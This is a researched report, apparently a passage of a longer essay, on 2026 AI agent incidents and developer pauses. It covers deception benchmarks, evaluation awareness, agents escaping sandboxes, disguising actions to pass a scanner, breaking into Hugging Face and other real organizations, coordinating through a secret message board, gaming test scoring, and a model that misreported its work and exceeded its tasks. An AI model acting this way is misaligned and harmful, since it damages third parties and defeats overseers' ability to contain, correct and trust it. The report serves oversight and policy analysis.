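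Recent models still differ widely in how often they deceive. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested agents in a game in which one agent knew that a certain room was deadly and the others did not. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of the runs in which it had this knowledge (95% confidence interval 2–17%). Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every such run, with a lower confidence limit of 93%. There were enough runs to show that GPT-5.6 Terra deceived less often than the other three, but not enough to tell whether its rate is closer to one run in 50 or one in six.

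The count also depends on what the researchers classify as deception. The two Claude models mostly suggested the deadly room to another agent. Grok 4.6 usually withheld what it knew, by staying silent or endorsing a plan that put another agent in the room. If the researchers had not counted withholding, Grok's rate would have been 31% instead of 100%. The models deceived only other agents in a game, so this is weak evidence of how they treat their developers.

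Even for one model and one definition, the deception rate changes with the circumstances. *DecepEval* (2026) compares nine models under neutral conditions and under conditions that give them a reason to deceive. On average, the inducement raised the deception rate by about 42 percentage points, and in one case by almost 97. Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate under neutral conditions and the highest under inducement. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate under inducement but still deceived in nearly half of cases.

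A developer cannot treat one deception rate as a property of the model, because the rate can change with the pressure applied in the test. A single lie told without inducement is more worrying than one told under heavy pressure, since customers are more likely to encounter neutral conditions. But Grok 4.5's results show that good behavior under neutral conditions does not guarantee good behavior under pressure, so a model that passes neutral tests should still be tested under pressure.

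Large studies also often use another AI model to judge whether each statement was deceptive. *AgentDecept* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge every run three times, although it was also one of the models being tested and had one of the higher deception rates. If the judge wrongly finds deception in 5% of honest runs and its mistakes are independent, requiring two of three votes lowers the error rate to about 0.7%. But if it misreads the same ambiguous sentence in the same way each time, the error rate stays at 5%, or 50 false verdicts in 1,000 honest runs. That is tolerable when comparing averages, but not under a rule that takes a product off the market after one verdict.

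### Tests that a model recognizes

A model that recognizes a test may not behave as it would for a customer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognize tests, and if they behave differently as a result, developers can no longer rely on those tests in their safety frameworks. The benchmark measures both how well models recognize tests and how easy each test is to recognize.

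But a model can recognize a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews several studies of this distinction. In one, only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. Another found that when models mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test, this has little effect on their behavior. In the Shanghai researchers' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers almost three times as often when told that nobody was watching, but given these studies, that result looks more like an exception than the rule.

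A small difference between observed and unobserved behavior can still matter when the behavior is rare. If a model never copied itself under observation but did so in 0.5% of unobserved tasks, most of these studies would record almost no effect, yet 10 million unobserved tasks would produce 50,000 copies. The studies concern compliance with requests, not replication, so this example only illustrates scale. Still, finding little effect on average is not enough to show that clean test results can be trusted for behavior that should happen less than once in a million tasks.

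Recognizing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. If the agent in the test case took the scenario for a game, it might have copied itself because the game seemed to call for it. The copy would then be weaker evidence of how the agent behaves in ordinary use. The developer could look for signs of this in the agent's reasoning, then repeat the task with the artificial details removed. If the agent still copied itself, the developer could no longer attribute the copying to the artificial test.

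## What developers did after the incidents of 2026

A developer that sees one violation usually has to act before it can estimate how often such violations occur, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to do this repeatedly in 2026. In September, OpenAI halted work on all its most capable models because of one agent's behavior in a single training run. Most of the other halts followed several events, and the companies mostly presented them as their own decisions, not as something a published threshold required.

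### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended its staff's access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the task's public rules called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted them on GitHub.

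On another task, a scanner blocked the model when it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner but told its user about the disguise, which makes this a poor example of deceiving an overseer. Both cases are closer to power-seeking, because the model exceeded its access, though apparently only to finish its task.

OpenAI writes that it paused access "due to incidents like these", so it was responding to more than one event. Its 20 July post does not cite a threshold. Before restoring access, the company replayed some of the earlier tasks with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions that the monitoring missed to be minor. In one of these, the model connected to other machines assigned to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to connect to other employees' machines without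 a good reason.

OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and several weeks later it reported that there had been no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the restoration. OpenAI's standard was whether the remaining violations were serious, while Russell's recall rule would require a company to show that a violation could never happen again.

The GitHub post also shows how quickly one unapproved act can become impossible to undo. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the model's method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. No harm followed, but if the model had published something dangerous, deleting the post would not have stopped it from spreading either.

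The AI blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that something has already gone badly wrong if a model is searching for a way out of its sandbox, even if it doesn't find one. This standard is stricter than one that counts only successful escapes. It would also have given OpenAI an earlier warning, provided someone was looking for failed attempts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

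In July, OpenAI agents escaped from internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, though several models were involved, all with reduced safeguards. The agents had not been assigned to attack Hugging Face.

One could count this as one incident or as hundreds. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Because the agents shared a cause and coordinated through a secret message board, treating them as 700 independent violations would be misleading. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization,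 examined only the events of 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had asked them to.

The behavior behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A rule requiring a stop at the first escape might have prevented the attack if staff had noticed an earlier escape and continued anyway, but it could not have helped with signs that nobody noticed.

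On 20 July, a week after the period METR examined, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. That day it shut down the service that ran software for training, and it later let some of the work resume under tighter limits, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

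OpenAI announced the later, better-known pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding desired behavior. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's later post *Path to Astra*.

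OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack, and the other was the finding that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, which The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* dates to 7 August. A written threshold therefore probably contributed to the slowdown, so the slowdown does not show how OpenAI would have responded to the attack alone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the decision by writing that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" its safety work, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That commitment depends on what OpenAI's leaders believe, so outsiders can hardly check whether the company keeps it.

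### Thirty minutes to explain an alert

Another of OpenAI's August measures comes close to a written rule that a single instance requires a pause. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), staff must immediately pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This is stricter than requiring a pause after one confirmed violation, because an unexplained alert is enough.

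Suppose OpenAI's monitoring flagged the one unapproved copy in 1,000 test runs. Staff would have half an hour to show that no such copy existed. If they could not, they would have to pause the tests, even if the copy had caused no harm and they did not know how often the agent would make another.

This rule is much less drastic than a recall because it stops one activity and leaves the company free to continue others, so a mistaken stop does relatively little harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a similarly selective approach after the attack, in which OpenAI assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume. The monitoring requires 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web.

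### Anthropic's three breached organizations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Three models were involved, and one of them published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached a real organization during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

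A configuration error can make such breaches hard to interpret. If testers tell a model to attack a practice target and accidentally expose a real one, the model may be unable to tell the two apart. The breach would still prove that the model can break into a real system, but it would be weak evidence that the model tends to ignore limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had first got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, which is stronger evidence of that tendency.

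In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. But at the end of the month it announced pauses of its own. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet. It also paused some evaluations, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026).

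Anthropic announced these pauses a month after disclosing the three breaches, which suggests it was weighing accumulated evidence more than responding automatically to one event. That would fit its policy, which relies on an overall judgment of risk. The word "some" also matters, because a company can stop the activity that produced a violation and still keep using the model involved.

### One agent on 20 September

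The September case is the strongest evidence that one event can lead a frontier developer to pause training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report at length. An agent had to identify a person from clues, using a stored copy of the web. OpenAI meant it to have no live internet access, but after its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly told it the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions.

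The questions themselves were harmless, but OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The company explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, an assumption that one successful connection proved false.

OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model, although the training process had correctly penalized the behavior. This decision comes closer than any of the other cases to the termination that the Oxford signatories wanted, but it falls short because a developer can abandon a model's training without deleting the model and all its copies.

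The immediate response was less impressive than the later pause. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute procedure covered this run, as it probably did for one of the company's most capable models, they missed the deadline by about two hours. The effectiveness of a written trigger therefore depends on both the shutdown mechanism and the staff who have to use it.

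OpenAI may also have been responding to more than one event. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the company had improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but not enough. The agent's escape may have mattered mainly because it was a second failure. If it had happened in May, OpenAI might have fixed the gap and carried on, since it had failed to act on earlier warning signs.

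OpenAI also faced public pressure. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents had found keys for accessing government data at the Department of Education but ultimately gathered only public information. Agents also went beyond their instructions by reposting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet.

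Condon links the pause to these disclosures, while TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cites OpenAI's report, which links it to the separate escape on 20 September. The report is better evidence of the official reason because it identifies the assumption that failed. But given the timing, bad publicity could have made a wider pause more attractive.

The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the pause had lasted 11 days, which implies that OpenAI counted from the day of the escape. OpenAI had announced the wider pause only six days before training resumed.

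OpenAI had said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defenses further. During those tests, teams of its agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, as OpenAI had asked them to. OpenAI treated the results as a list of flaws to repair. Under a red line that prohibits the ability to escape, however, the tests that allowed OpenAI to restart would have been further evidence of a breach, because they showed that the agents could escape.

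Outside checks of OpenAI's defenses were limited. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. When OpenAI announced the pause, it had said it would resume only once it was itself confident in additional safeguards.

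### When the evidence is a rate

OpenAI based its most consequential decision about deception on a pattern in tests. On 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and exceeded its authorized tasks without checking with the user.

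Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave no numerical threshold in these accounts of the decision. The comparison with the predecessor, which also showed deception, implies that some deception was tolerable. Jain described a trade-off, which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains in part: the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. A rule that disqualified a model after one deceptive act would probably have excluded both versions.

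The decision also applied only to one product, not to everything built from the same base model. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause, reward the correct behavior in further training, and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Reusing the base model makes sense if the problem came from later stages of training, but if it came from the base model itself, the next version may inherit it.

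The UK government's AI Security Institute tested agents with access to the live internet, and they took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. Counting affected runs is better than counting actions because actions in the same run are not independent.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could work more like real attackers, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. At Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for OpenAI, a configuration error gave agents access they were not supposed to have. In its account of both incidents, OpenAI emphasizes containment and safer test environments, so that outside laboratories can continue testing. That is a reasonable response to behavior seen with safeguards off,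 and stopping all such tests would have made the behavior harder to study.

The institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, again without the classifiers. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten runs of each model, a tester would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one such attack by Astra and a 48% chance of seeing one by Sol. Seeing a first attack by each model would not have shown that Astra behaved this way more than four times as often.

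The institute published these figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. They do not describe the released product, which has safeguards that the tested version lacked. Still, OpenAI released the model with the highest published rate of misbehavior in these cases, but halted its most advanced work because one agent had asked a chatbot questions. The difference makes more sense if OpenAI was judging its containment and safeguards, because a simulated attack leaves those intact.

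### Break-ins and the red lines

The table compares the five cases in which a company stopped something. The "closest red line" is a judgment about the behavior and does not mean the company said a line had been crossed.

| Case | Events | Setting | Closest red line | What stopped | Written threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Several | Internal use, including an evaluation | Power-seeking | Staff access | None cited |
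| Attack on Hugging Face | One attack by about 700 agents, after earlier warnings | Test, with real victims | Cyberattacks | A training service, then two weeks of some training | Only for Astra's ability |
| Anthropic's breaches | At least three | Tests, with real victims | Cyberattacks | Some training and evaluations | Overall risk, judged case by case |
| Escape on 20 September | One, after the July attack | Training | Power-seeking | Most work on the most capable models | None cited; a safety case failed |
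| GPT-6.1 Astra | A pattern | Tests | Deception of overseers | Release | An internal bar |

The agents in the July attack gained access to systems and communicated through unauthorized channels, but neither action is self-replication, because neither produces a working copy of a model. Breaking into computers and self-replicating do require overlapping skills, as Palisade Research's replication tests showed. Russell wanted the kill switch to cover both behaviors, so the difference would not have mattered to him.

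Whether such an incident counts as power-seeking depends on how much weight one gives to purpose. An agent that breaks into a system to improve its test score has gained access beyond its permissions, so it meets a definition based on permissions, but it may not be seeking to keep that access after the test. Under the Beijing clause, an evaluator would also have to decide whether the gain was "undue". The September agent gained very little power from 19 questions to a chatbot.

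Deception of overseers is clearest in the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, because misreporting completed work can mislead a developer about what a model does.

### Whether these stops support a written rule

OpenAI's September pause weakens the argument that a single event could never justify halting a frontier developer's work. A small event led to a broad pause, and the company survived it. If OpenAI could pause voluntarily, it could have promised in advance to do so. A written rule would have been most useful earlier in the year, when staff noticed warning signs but did not act on them.

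But these stops were temporary, except that one model's training was ended and one release was cancelled. The companies chose the scope of the stops after examining what had happened. One of OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. They are poor evidence that a company could tolerate the indefinite recall that Russell proposed, particularly for a product that customers already use. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said even the September pause hurt its competitive position.

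The number of incidents is another reason to use judgment. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by late September. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Many of the episodes may be trivial. But if a developer had 20,000 of them and only one in 1,000 justified an 11-day halt, the halts would total 220 days, assuming they did not overlap.

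Stopping only one run avoids most of this disruption, so the evidence supports a written rule for stopping individual runs much more strongly than a company-wide one. OpenAI has already adopted such a rule, and its failure to stop the September run promptly is a reason to test the mechanism, not to return to case-by-case decisions. Developers could then decide whether to halt other work based on what they learned from the event. For example, a misunderstood instruction might affect one run, while a gap in network restrictions could affect every agent that shares the network.

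Some of the facts show failures to notice or to act, which fit neither a habit of stopping after very few events nor careful case-by-case judgment. OpenAI missed warning signs, so it neither stopped after them nor weighed their context. On 20 September, staff did not stop the run promptly or clearly decide to let it continue. Such failures would undermine either approach.

Anthropic's decision in November is even harder to explain by the number of incidents, because Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. On 30 November, he announced that the company would delay the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger security and alignment before starting this stage, and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.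 Smaller research projects continued.

The planned delay was longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses, although it did not follow a violation. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Both measures are closer to capability thresholds than to a rule triggered by a first violation, which would not have required either.

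Amodei nevertheless argued that only a law, not voluntary measures, could ensure widespread compliance. The same day, OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take longer to secure their systems do not lose out to faster competitors. Florida's attorney general had already asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Such an order would take the decision to restart away from the company, whether it had stopped after one event, several or none.
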